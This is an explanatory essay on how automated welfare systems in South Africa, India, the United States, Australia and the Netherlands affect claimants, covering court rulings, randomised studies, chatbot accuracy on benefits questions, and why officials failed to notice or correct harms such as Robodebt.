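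The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compares an applicant's details with government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and home affairs. It also asks banks how much money has come into her account that month. If the total is above R624, she doesn't qualify. The bank's answer takes priority when the two checks conflict.

Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to buy school shoes for his daughter. The bank check counts the R700 as her income, so she loses that month's grant. If she can't find the shoes and sends the money back, the check may count the same R700 again as his income. The check also counts loans as income. SASSA called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports.

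The databases were also out of date and still listed people who had left a job or finished a course. A 2021 report by a university research unit and the Treasury estimated that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, about 35%, were wrongly refused because the employment data were one to two years old. That estimate predates the 2022 rules, so it shows how unreliable such data can be, but not how many people the later system excluded. The government argued that applicants should keep their entries up to date. Judge Leonard Twala called this absurd, since the databases belong to the government.

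The appeal could not correct either mistake. A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal, again online, but could not submit new evidence, and the original application form had no place to upload any. So the woman with the shoe money could not send her brother's message explaining the payment. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

The Treasury defended the rest of the system on several grounds. It argued that a grant this large attracts fraud, and that no other method proves income as reliably as a bank record. It said that online applications are quick, and that equipping offices to take them in person would cost money. Someone without a smartphone, it suggested, could borrow one from a friend, a relative or the local chief. It also argued that the country could not afford many more recipients, with a budget deficit of R321.6 billion in 2024–25.

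Twala accepted that a public benefit needs safeguards, but held that they must be reasonable and may not serve to keep eligible people out. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but had budgeted for at most 10.5 million. Paying the roughly 10 million eligible people who don't receive the grant would cost about R46 billion a year at R370 a month. The online form and the checks don't account for all of them, but the sum shows how much a government can save when eligible people are not paid.

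In January 2025 Twala declared several of the regulations unconstitutional. He ordered the government to accept applications at SASSA's offices and to accept new evidence on appeal. He defined income as regular money from work, business or investments. He also told the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit, and to find out why 10% to 15% of approved recipients were not paid each month.

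The judge struck down the database and bank checks altogether, which left SASSA with little except the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire. A narrower order might have let the agency keep using bank records to question claims, provided it let people explain a deposit before refusing them. The Institute for Economic Justice, the think tank that brought the case with the campaign group #PayTheGrants, had proposed something close to this as a fallback, under which SASSA would have had to ignore the bank results until it fixed their faults.

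It is hard to tell how many people the online form itself excluded. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to about 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in successful applications to the new digital process. But the same regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have reduced approvals even if every office had stayed open to applicants. The limit rose to R624 later that year after another court case.

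Twala let the government appeal because the case was complex and serious, allAfrica reported. The Treasury argues that he wrongly treated the grant as a general remedy for poverty, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the finance minister told the Supreme Court of Appeal that the state "can't afford to do more" (Nemakonde, 2026, *Sassa SRD grant*). GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the Treasury estimates Twala's order would cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough for people without phones, internet access or digital skills.

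Whether to offer another way to claim is separate from the cost of a larger grant. The government could accept applications at its offices and still keep the grant at R370. More eligible people would then receive it, which would cost money, but the government would be giving up a saving it made by not paying people who qualified under its own rules.

The court had not ruled by 25 November, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the government had extended the grant to March 2028. A permanent income support policy is on hold until the judgment because its designers based it on the grant's existing rules.

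### Fingerprints at the ration shop

An automated channel can also exclude people whom an agency has already approved, if they have to prove their identity each time they collect a benefit. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, the government installed fingerprint readers in the shops that sell subsidised food. A household had to link its ration card to the Aadhaar number (the national identity number) of at least one member. The reader compared a linked member's fingerprint with the national database before the shopkeeper handed over the grain.

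The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the change in a large randomised experiment in which some areas got the readers earlier than others. The fingerprint requirement alone did not measurably reduce the amount of food that went missing before it reached households, and it made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. Nearly a quarter of households had not linked an identity number beforehand, and the value of the food they received fell by about 10%.

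The government later used the readers' records of who had collected food to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and sent less to shops that appeared to have some left over. Much less food then went missing, but eligible households also received less. A shopkeeper who had sold the missing grain months earlier could pass the shortage on to customers.

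## Does automation raise or lower the burden overall?

Economists in Jharkhand could measure how fingerprint readers affected the average household because some areas got the readers before others. Most evidence on automated welfare, however, comes from lawsuits, audits and interviews. These sources show in detail how a system hurts people, but they can't show whether claimants as a whole have more to do than they had at a staffed office, because claimants who had no trouble rarely sue.

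### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares people who dealt with the new system to similar people who did not. Enrolment rises in a recession and falls in a boom whatever software an agency uses, so in a simple before-and-after count, a change caused by the economy can look like an effect of the software.

Researchers also need to know whether the people who left the caseload were eligible. If a caseload falls from 100,000 to 90,000, the 10,000 who left may all have been ineligible, or 8,000 of them may have qualified. Caseload and take-up figures also count a woman who gets her benefit after eleven phone calls as a success, so researchers have to ask claimants how long the process took and how worried they were.

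The strongest causal study of automation, from Indiana, has a good comparison group and a lot of evidence on who lost benefits, but it does not measure claimants' time or distress.

### Indiana's automated counties

In December 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion to process applications and renewals for food assistance (SNAP), Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children. Until then, a local caseworker had looked after a set of families and guided them through the paperwork. About 1,500 of the state agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Families now applied online or by phone, their documents went into a computerised queue, and they spoke to a different worker each time they rang.

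The system started in 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007 and had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties by May 2008. It worked so badly that Indiana stopped the expansion in January 2009 and ended the contract that December. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used the counties that never got it as a comparison group, leaving out the two most populous. They had records on nearly 3 million recipients, linked to tax data. Their method, called difference-in-differences, is simple at heart:

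effect = change in automated counties − change in the other counties

If food assistance had grown by 5% in the other counties and shrunk by 10% in the automated ones, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 15%. The method assumes both groups would have followed the same path without IBM. This is believable because their food assistance caseloads had moved almost in parallel for the previous 18 years.

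| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Effect on enrolment after one year | Effect six years after the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | −24% | None |
| Food assistance | 6–12 months | −15% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% | −2% |

The system reduced new enrolment by similar amounts in all three programmes. The big differences between programmes were among people already enrolled, who had to renew. Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits before the change, in case TANF recipients were worse at paperwork. Over the next three years, the system cut these people's TANF enrolment by 11.5% and their food assistance enrolment by 4.2%, and left their Medicaid enrolment almost unchanged. They dealt with the same call centres for all three benefits, but were most likely to lose TANF, which they had to renew most often.

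Each renewal was another chance for a document to go missing, and a single missing document could lead to a refusal. The refusal notice did not identify the mistake. The backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. One woman missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain, but it still cut off her benefits.

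TANF enrolment recovered fully, probably because lifetime limits mean few people stay on it for long. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after IBM's system ended. The Medicaid figures are the least certain, because the early fall was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the state automating whole regions at a time.

### Who lost benefits in Indiana

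Economists have long disagreed about which people paperwork keeps from claiming benefits. One theory is that it deters those who need the money least, because they won't spend hours on a form for a small gain. Another is that it stops people who are ill, exhausted or unable to give it enough attention, who tend to need the money most.

In Indiana, automation screened out mainly better-off applicants for food assistance, but it also led needier recipients to leave the programme. New recipients in the automated counties had incomes 8.9% lower than new recipients would have had without automation. People leaving the programme also had incomes 7.9% lower, and a disability rate 5.1% higher, than leavers would have had without it. Recipients as a whole were slightly poorer, and that average alone would have made the hurdles appear to be working well.

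Some of the people kept out were probably ineligible. The share of food assistance cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, and reducing fraud had been one of the state's aims. But that comparison covers the whole state, so it doesn't separate the automated counties from the others.

The losses also extended beyond benefits. Bhardwaj and Tabak's *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime* used the same staggered rollout and found more unpaid debts sent to debt collectors, more bankruptcies and lower credit scores.

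These studies measure the combined effect of everything Indiana changed at once. The state outsourced the work, centralised it, took away people's caseworkers and became less tolerant of mistakes, while officials still made the final decisions on eligibility. Remote claiming alone need not do this much damage. Avraham Ebenstein and Kevin Stange studied American states that replaced in-person claims for unemployment insurance with phone and internet claims, and found no appreciable effect on take-up. Indiana's losses therefore seem to have come mostly from the queues, the lost documents and the rigid refusals. An agency could in principle automate without these faults, but they are common in large new systems, and Indiana's families had no older process to fall back on.

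### When the agency uses what it already knows

IBM's system required electronic copies of everything, so families had to resubmit papers that their county office already had. Software can also make such requests unnecessary. Massachusetts used to choose a health plan for poor residents who qualified for subsidised insurance but had not picked one. When it stopped, these residents had to choose a plan themselves. The economists Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found that this extra step cut enrolment by 33% and disproportionately excluded young, healthy and poor people.

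Prefilled forms can help almost as much. Eric Bettinger and colleagues tested one with low-income American families who were having their taxes done. Software copied much of the federal student aid form from the tax return, and the tax preparer asked the remaining questions, which took about ten minutes. Among students finishing high school, the share who completed two years of college rose from 28% to 36%. Telling other families how much aid they could expect, without helping them with the form, had no significant effect. The test doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of the preparer's help.

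The largest trial of automatic renewal came in 2023, when a pandemic rule that had kept people enrolled in Medicaid ended and states had to recheck everyone's eligibility. States must first try to renew people from existing data, and send a form only if that fails. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that most of the people who kept their coverage were renewed from existing data, without having to do anything. These renewals are easy to overlook because claimants have no reason to complain about them. About 25 million people lost coverage, 69% of them for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form.

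The automatic renewals had a serious fault of their own in about thirty states, where the software tested the family as a unit even though children qualify for Medicaid at higher family incomes than their parents do. If the records could not confirm that a parent was eligible, the family had to return a form, and if they did not, the software removed the child too. The federal government made the states correct this, and nearly half a million people regained coverage.

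### Work requirements and the people records miss

States will rely heavily on automatic checks to carry out the American budget law of July 2025. By January 2027, they must require many adults on Medicaid who aren't exempt to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. States must use available data before asking a person for proof. Payroll data can confirm an employee's wages, but they generally miss self-employment and can't show that someone is looking after a disabled parent.

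Arkansas imposed a similar requirement in 2018 and also began by matching records, which exempted most people from reporting. The rest had to report their hours every month, at first only through a website. More than 18,000 people lost coverage by the end of the year. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states and found no significant rise in employment. They estimated that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. A third of those subject to the requirement had not heard of it.

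The matching succeeded in sparing many people from filling in a form. But people whose work was irregular, or whose reasons for not working appeared in no database, still had to use the website, and they had the most to explain. The new law may work better if states have more data than Arkansas did, but its effect will depend heavily on what happens to people whose records are inconclusive.

### Changing the interview, not the software

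In Missouri, eligible people lost food assistance because they couldn't get through to the interview line. Interviews also exclude people in places where the phones work better. Los Angeles County refused one in three of the online applications it received over seven months in 2018 and 2019 because the applicant missed an interview, and only 6.5% because the applicant was ineligible. Officials had picked the interview times without asking applicants, and notified them by post.

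Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, tested an alternative to relying on scheduled interviews alone. All 65,000 applicants got the usual appointment, and a randomly chosen group also got a message with a number they could ring for an interview whenever it suited them. The message raised approvals within the 30-day limit by 6.2 percentage points, or 13%, and raised the share approved within five days from 14% to 28%. Only about half the group rang the number. The extra approvals went to people who appeared eligible, and applicants outside the group did no worse than before.

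After five months, the share of people who had ever received the benefit was only 2.2 percentage points higher in the group with the phone number. The phone number led to 62 more on-time approvals per 1,000 applicants, but about 40 of those 62 people would eventually have received the benefit without it, by reapplying or settling a delayed claim. They would have had to do the work twice and wait longer for food money, which a study that counted only final enrolment would have missed.

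Boulder County in Colorado began letting applicants interview at any time in December 2022, but few of them knew about it. *Administrative Checkpoints, Burdens, and Human-Centered Design* (Kim, Herd and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which applicants with odd case numbers got three text messages saying that they had to do an interview and could call to do it early. Those with even numbers got only the usual letter. Among 1,554 applicants, the texts raised the share who completed their scheduled interview by 10.7 percentage points and approvals by six to seven points, from a base of about 34%. The texts reminded people of the interview and also told them about the flexible hours, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

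Timing also affects renewals. San Francisco spread its renewal interviews randomly over the month, but everyone had the same end-of-month deadline, so people with late interviews had little time to reschedule or find a missing document. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, found that later interviews cut successful renewals by 22%. Most people who lost the benefit for this reason were soon back on it, but a quarter stayed off for more than a year. They were as needy as the average recipient.

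Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2025), in *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, linked the applicants in both Californian cities to their credit records. In San Francisco, people who lost food assistance because of a late interview owed about $500 more on their credit cards a year later. In Los Angeles, those who were approved because of the phone number owed $2,436 less in the third year. The second figure is probably less reliable, because the researchers scaled it up from a difference of about $150 across everyone offered the phone number, assuming that the offer affected people's debts only by getting them approved. By the third year, many people in the comparison group had also been receiving the benefit for years. Still, the results suggest that small hurdles also turn away people for whom the money makes a real difference.

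None of these experiments tested automation. They kept the eligibility rules and the interview, and changed only when people could do the interview or how they heard about it. But the gains are large for such small changes, and software can send a text for almost nothing. The experiments also suggest that an agency could automate its eligibility calculation perfectly and still lose a third of its applicants at the next step.

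### Asking a chatbot

A claimant who can't reach an official can now ask a chatbot to explain a letter in plain words at any hour. But the right answer may depend on her state, her county, and a fact she hasn't thought to mention.

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on 459 questions of the kind claimants ask, using marking criteria checked by experts on food assistance. As of 12 October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, had scored 77%. In an earlier comparison, several models averaged 28% when they answered straight away, 33% with web search, 53% when they could ask follow-up questions, and 58% with both. Asking questions improved accuracy much more than searching did, so a chatbot also needs to conduct a kind of interview, and the claimant has to know the answers.

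The models did worst on local procedures (such as how to rearrange a missed interview), recent changes to the rules for immigrants, and cases that combined several rules. Local procedures are what people would otherwise ring the office about. Vals AI concludes that general-purpose models are not yet reliable enough for this, but it did not put the same questions to officials, who also make mistakes. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of food assistance denials are incorrect. A claimant can appeal against a denial, but if a chatbot wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and no agency will have a record of it.

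In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained advisers catch such mistakes. They gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 multiple-choice questions each about difficult food assistance cases. Some caseworkers worked alone, while others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers controlled how many suggestions were right.

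| Suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbot's help was valuable to caseworkers, especially on hard questions, where a chatbot that was always right raised their accuracy from 22% to 65%. Even then, they rejected or overlooked about a third of its correct answers. When the chatbot was wrong, many followed it. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so if 75 in 100 caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own, only about 25 would do so after seeing it.

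The caseworkers were not supposed to look anything up, so 49% probably understates how well they normally advise clients. Chatbot use may also decline in practice. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which describes a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, reports that people tended to use it less over time.

There is less evidence on claimants themselves. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people who had been refused food assistance at least once, and let them try a chatbot based on Indiana's policy manual. They liked the clear explanations and being able to ask questions without embarrassment. One said "you can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care". But some worried about where their data would go, and one said they would double-check an answer on the official website and by phoning the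 office, which would mean waiting in the phone queue that the chatbot was meant to replace. Five of the ten accepted the answers without checking.

Checking a chatbot's answers is a new compliance cost, and the risk of not checking is hard to judge from the conversation alone. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on general information searches, people who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot was wrong, as did people who thought they knew the topic, while digital literacy helped. The ten people in the benefits study rated their own digital skills highly, and nine had a university or professional degree, so other claimants may find it harder to spot a bad answer.

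### Who bears the costs

The burden falls unevenly, although not always on the groups one would expect. In Indiana, enrolment fell most in the poorest counties, and people leaving food assistance in the automated counties were 3.5% more likely to be non-white. A deaf applicant waited much longer for her benefits because IBM insisted on a telephone interview.

*Improving Digital Inclusion in E-government Services in the European Union*, a review of 76 articles, found that age, education, digital skills and income most often affected whether people could use online services. Most of the recommendations it collected were about educating citizens, which would require more learning from the people who already find it hardest.

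Older people are not worse off at every step. In Boulder, younger applicants missed more interviews, as did homeless people and those who had applied online. In Los Angeles, just over half of unemployed applicants were approved, compared with only a third of those with jobs, who missed far more interviews. Some working applicants will have earned too much to qualify, but people also told researchers that the appointments clashed with their shifts. A website that is always open suits working applicants better than a phone call at a time the county chooses.

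Software can lower language barriers cheaply. Boulder sent its texts in English and Spanish, and Kim and colleagues found that they worked equally well whichever language an applicant preferred. This finding doesn't cover people who read neither. The texts helped larger households less, and these households may have more to gain from the benefit but less time to deal with it.

Chatbots may add another gap between claimants, because many of the more accurate models cost money to use. This fits Herd and Moynihan's argument that the total burden in the United States has fallen while inequality in burdens has grown. Most of the benefit of automation goes to confident users with steady jobs and tidy records, while people whose circumstances change every month face most of the checks.

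### Can anyone add these costs up?

Judging that automation lowers the burden overall requires adding up hours on the phone, lost money and nights of worry, which have no common unit. Researchers can survey people about how hard a process was, but the answers are incomplete. After the Boulder experiment, the researchers texted 1,537 applicants. Only 470 said whether they had known about the interview, and 225 said how easy it had been to know what to do. People who have given up on an agency are presumably less likely to answer its questions.

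One reply is that comparing two designs doesn't always require a total, because a design that does better on every measure is better however the measures are weighted. Boulder's texts, for example, led to more completed interviews, earlier interviews and more approvals, and recipients were nine percentage points more likely to say they had known an interview was required.

Another way to measure burden is to watch what people do. If a small hurdle makes thousands of eligible people drop out, it must have burdened them, even if nobody can say how much of the burden was confusion and how much was fear. Halling and Baekgaard conclude from their review that research supports the claim that burdens have real consequences. But this method doesn't measure the harm to people who persevered, like the Universal Credit claimants who spent months disputing their earnings records.

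The overall effect is harder to judge when automation lowers one burden and raises another. Suppose an online system saves 100,000 claimants two hours each, but 1,500 households wrongly lose food assistance for a year. Homonoff and colleagues put that loss at over $2,000 per household in San Francisco. In total, claimants save 200,000 hours and lose about $3 million. If an hour of their time is worth $15, the gains and losses are equal, and at $20 the gains are larger. But the average obscures the fact that nearly all claimants gain a little time while a few households lose a year of food assistance, and better surveys would not settle how much weight those households should get.

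A published figure for each effect of automation would at least let people argue about how much weight each deserves. American agencies already produce one for payment errors in food assistance, because federal reviewers regularly sample cases to look for them. Daw and colleagues note that these reviews don't focus on access, or on eligible households that never complete an application. A state that automates its offices will therefore find out fairly soon if it is overpaying people, but it may have no figure for eligible people who gave up on applying.

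## Why do distant officials fail to see or correct the harm?

Missouri's managers had evidence of the harm because the state's phone system counted every caller it turned away, but the state went on refusing those people food assistance for missing their interviews. In other cases, the officials who could change a system saw only totals, and the harm to claimants was visible only to people who had no power to fix it.

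Three groups are supposed to catch an automated decision system's mistakes. An official may review a single result before the agency acts on it. Managers and ministers run the programme as a whole. Outside the agency, tribunals, courts, auditors, ombudsmen and parliaments examine what it has done. The table lists what each group might have known about the woman in the Robodebt example, who earned A$26,000 in half a year and then truthfully reported no earnings while on benefit.

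| Who | What they could see | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| An official reviewing her debt | Her yearly income, her benefit record and whether she had replied | Her debt |
| Managers and ministers | How many debts the scheme had raised and how much it had recovered | The whole scheme |
| A tribunal hearing her appeal | Her payslips and her own account | Her debt |
| An ombudsman | Complaints, and the documents the department handed over | Nothing directly, but it could recommend changes |

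The tribunal could tell that her debt was wrong, but not how many others were wrong for the same reason. Managers, who knew the total number of debts, could not detect the error in hers from that figure.

### The official who checks a result

Governments often answer worries about automation by promising that a person will review the results. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they rely on reviewers to tell good advice from bad, which people do poorly in experiments. Participants accept many wrong recommendations and overrule many right ones. Review may therefore do little to make a faulty tool safer, but promising it makes the tool easier for an agency to adopt. The agency can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Australia's health department, for example, forbade care assessors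 to override a tool's results, then blamed the assessors' answers for some of the wrong results.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people treat advice from algorithms and human experts in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made a simulated decision about teachers' jobs. Some received an algorithm's prediction of how well a teacher would perform, and others received a human expert's. Other evidence cast doubt on the prediction.

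None of the three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, found automation bias, which would have meant following the algorithm more readily than the expert despite these warning signs. The second experiment did find selective adherence, meaning that participants accepted advice more readily when it fit a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, conducted with civil servants shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, did not find selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Some officials may also have guessed what the experiment was about.

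The finding of no automation bias is only partly reassuring, because comparing an algorithm with an expert can't show whether people defer too much to both. The Los Angeles chatbot experiment could detect excessive deference because some caseworkers received no suggestions. Many caseworkers followed wrong advice.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, tested 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants reviewed an AI's recommendations on loans or job applicants, and were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one file at a time can hardly detect discrimination. If a model wrongly rejects 30 of every 100 women and 20 of every 100 men, the reviewer cannot tell from a rejected woman's file whether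 she is one of the extra ten, because the difference appears only when someone compares the totals for women and men. A caseworker who receives flagged benefit claims one by one has the same problem.

### Reviewers with evidence of their own

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared six American state and county systems, partly to find out whether human review was real or only nominal. Dedyaev judged this by how often reviewers had rejected the software's advice. He agrees with Green that review was largely nominal where an official came in only after the software had reached a decision. Review worked better where the software only provided information and a person then decided.

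The best evidence for this comes from outside the benefit system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a risk score, then decide whether to send an investigator. Published figures show how often they reject the score's recommendation. Allegheny is the only one of the six places where such data confirm that early review is genuine, so the finding rests mostly on one county. It is also limited because Dedyaev coded all the cases alone.

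Staff who often reject a tool's advice may not be rejecting the right advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examined this in Allegheny, where a technical fault had caused the tool to show staff some miscalculated scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they did not depend on the score.

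Michigan's officials, who took part in many of the fraud findings that the state later reversed, were in a weaker position to judge. An official who has only a mismatch between two databases and an unanswered questionnaire can approve or reject the finding, but has little basis for choosing.

### What Robodebt's managers knew about the law

Two Australian departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services ran Centrelink and designed the scheme, while Social Services looked after the legislation. In November 2014, Social Services received advice that averaging people's income as proposed "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice on to Human Services at the time. Human Services still told its minister, Marise Payne, in a January 2015 brief that a draft of the plan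 might need a change in the law.

Social Services also raised concerns. Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Withnell knew automatic averaging would be central to the scheme and had deliberately misled them. It did not find that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee that considered the plan, since colleagues might by then have persuaded him that no new law was necessary. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, did not realise the advice was misleading. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed this to failings in the departments.

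Later legal doubts did not stop the scheme either. According to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), the inquiry found that several officials, including the chief counsel of Social Services, knew the scheme was illegal, but the legal advice remained in draft. A draft is easier to put aside than a signed opinion, although it may contain the same reasoning.

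Managers also had a financial reason not to examine the scheme closely. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records Commissioner Catherine Holmes's criticism of how far officials went to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The Royal Commission's chapter on Robodebt's costs described the "unreality" of the projected savings. Holmes recommended that departments write down the assumptions behind such forecasts and show them to the finance department, which otherwise can't test the figures.

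The Australian Public Service Commission found that almost none of the officials whose conduct it examined had challenged the status quo as concerns grew. Some asked for assurances but did not check whether anyone had acted on them. Even very experienced officials could not, or would not, have difficult conversations with colleagues and ministers. Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, did warn senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was charging people for debts they did not owe.

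### How Dutch warnings lost their force

Dutch tax officials also warned that the childcare benefit rules were ruining families. *Overlooking the obvious?* (van der Heijden and Kuipers, 2026) analyses 35 parliamentary hearings held under oath to explain why the officials' superiors did not act. It uses Herbert Simon's idea of decision premises, the assumptions that an organisation's goals, departments and reporting lines build into an official's job. An official on an anti-fraud team looks for fraud in a parent's file and may treat signs of hardship as somebody else's concern.

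According to the study, officials could have changed course on three occasions. In 2012 and 2013, members of parliament, childcare associations and the press objected when the tax office demanded full repayment from parents at a daycare provider under investigation. Officials concluded that the law was fine and only needed a better explanation.

In 2014, after a similar case, some tax officials wanted to reclaim only the contribution that parents had failed to pay. Under that rule, the mother in the earlier example would not have faced a ruinous debt. But after discussing it with the Ministry of Social Affairs, officials kept the existing rule because they did not want to imply that childcare was free. On the third occasion, the National Ombudsman and an internal inquiry both concluded that the tax office had wronged parents in a case involving about 300 families, but managers treated it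 as an isolated incident.

Because the ministry wrote the childcare rules and the tax office applied them, each had a reason to leave the problem to the other. When the ministry dismissed a concern, tax officials took this as confirmation that the legislature wanted the harsh result. When parents got into serious financial trouble, the ministry called it an implementation problem, which was the tax office's responsibility.

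Warnings could also be lost or toned down before they reached the top of the ministry. The tax office's concerns entered at the fourth level of the hierarchy, and an official at each level decided what to pass on. If four officials in turn each passed on half of the warnings they received, only five out of 80 would reach the top. Warnings that got through may also have changed from urgent pleas by people who had read the files into neutral policy memos. One junior minister testified that no memo had ever mentioned the "tummy ache" that tax officials said the policy gave them.

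Ministers and senior officials had an incentive to testify that nobody had clearly warned them, so the hearings may exaggerate how much information was lost on its way up the hierarchy. Van der Heijden and Kuipers also chose cases in which inaction was obvious, so their study can't show how often warnings get through.

Their other case suggests that a warning may not be enough even when it reaches officials. Gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen caused earthquakes that damaged people's homes. After a quake in 2012, the mining regulator told the responsible ministry that extraction should stop as quickly as possible. The minister commissioned more research, and extraction rose in the next two years. The ministry's main goal was revenue from gas, and the case involved no benefit software.

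### What agencies count

Managers who never meet claimants depend on figures, so they tend to notice what their agency counts. The federal reviewers who check American food assistance for payment errors also sample refusals. But they can count a refusal for a missed interview as correct if the state followed its procedure, however hard it was for the applicant to reach the agency. Errors in refusals also carry no financial penalty.

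Errors in payments will soon cost states much more. Under the budget law of July 2025, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to contribute between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, starting in the 2028 financial year for most of them. Suppose a state pays out $1 billion a year, including $75 million in overpayments. Its error rate is 7.5%, so it would have to contribute 5%, or $50 million. It decides to ask for more documents. This prevents $25 million of overpayments, but it also leads eligible households to give up $40 million of benefits. The state now pays out $935 million, including $50 million in overpayments:

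$50 million ÷ $935 million = 5.3%

The state no longer has to contribute anything, and its official accuracy has improved. The $40 million that eligible households lost does not count as an error.

Some agencies also publicise savings that outsiders can't check. New York's labour department said it had prevented more than $36 billion of unemployment benefit fraud. Dedyaev reports that when the State Comptroller's auditors asked for evidence, the department could not document the figure and refused to give them the data they needed. In the Netherlands, the tax office's special investigation teams had to bring in money for the ministries that supervised the office. Treating parents more leniently would have shown up as missing revenue.

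Prevented harm is harder to count than recovered money, but Dedyaev points out that governments can choose to measure it. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help, and an affiliated research laboratory measures the results. When the model wrongly flags someone, the county spends money helping a person who would have kept their home anyway, but that person is not left with a debt to disprove.

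### Why individual appeals miss the pattern

An appeal may be the first time anyone looks at all of a claimant's evidence, but it seldom reveals that thousands of other people have the same problem. Suppose an agency wrongly charges 10,000 people and 400 of them appeal. The agency drops 300 of the debts once it sees the payslips, and a tribunal cancels the other 100. If 50 tribunal members share those cases equally, each of them sees two. Although all 10,000 decisions were wrong, a manager might conclude that 99% were right because the agency lost only 100 cases at the tribunal.

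Daw and colleagues cite Jerry Mashaw's argument, from his study of American disability insurance, that appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors because they are so burdensome. People who are ill or frightened, or who don't understand the decision, are probably the least likely to appeal.

Agencies could learn more from the cases that do reach tribunals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four Australian agencies handled these cases. Services Australia alone had 9,068 new tribunal cases between July 2023 and May 2024. The agencies sometimes left cases to fairly junior lawyers, and in many they sent documents but did not attend the hearing. They made particularly little use of the cases they settled, which end without a ruling that others could read.

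In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that Robodebt's averaging alone could not establish a debt. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted she had never read a significant tribunal ruling from that year. Holmes found that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials' attention.

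*Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports the Royal Commission's finding that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning" in these rulings. Human Services kept averaging income. Neither department appealed to the tribunal's second level, where the cases would have become public.

Accepting losses in individual cases was also much cheaper for the government than testing the law. The debts averaged about A$4,100 per person, so giving up 1,000 people's debts would have cost about A$4.1 million. A defeat in a court whose ruling applied to every case would have put all A$1.76 billion at risk. Nobody need have calculated this, because a department that conceded each case it lost would have avoided such a ruling anyway.

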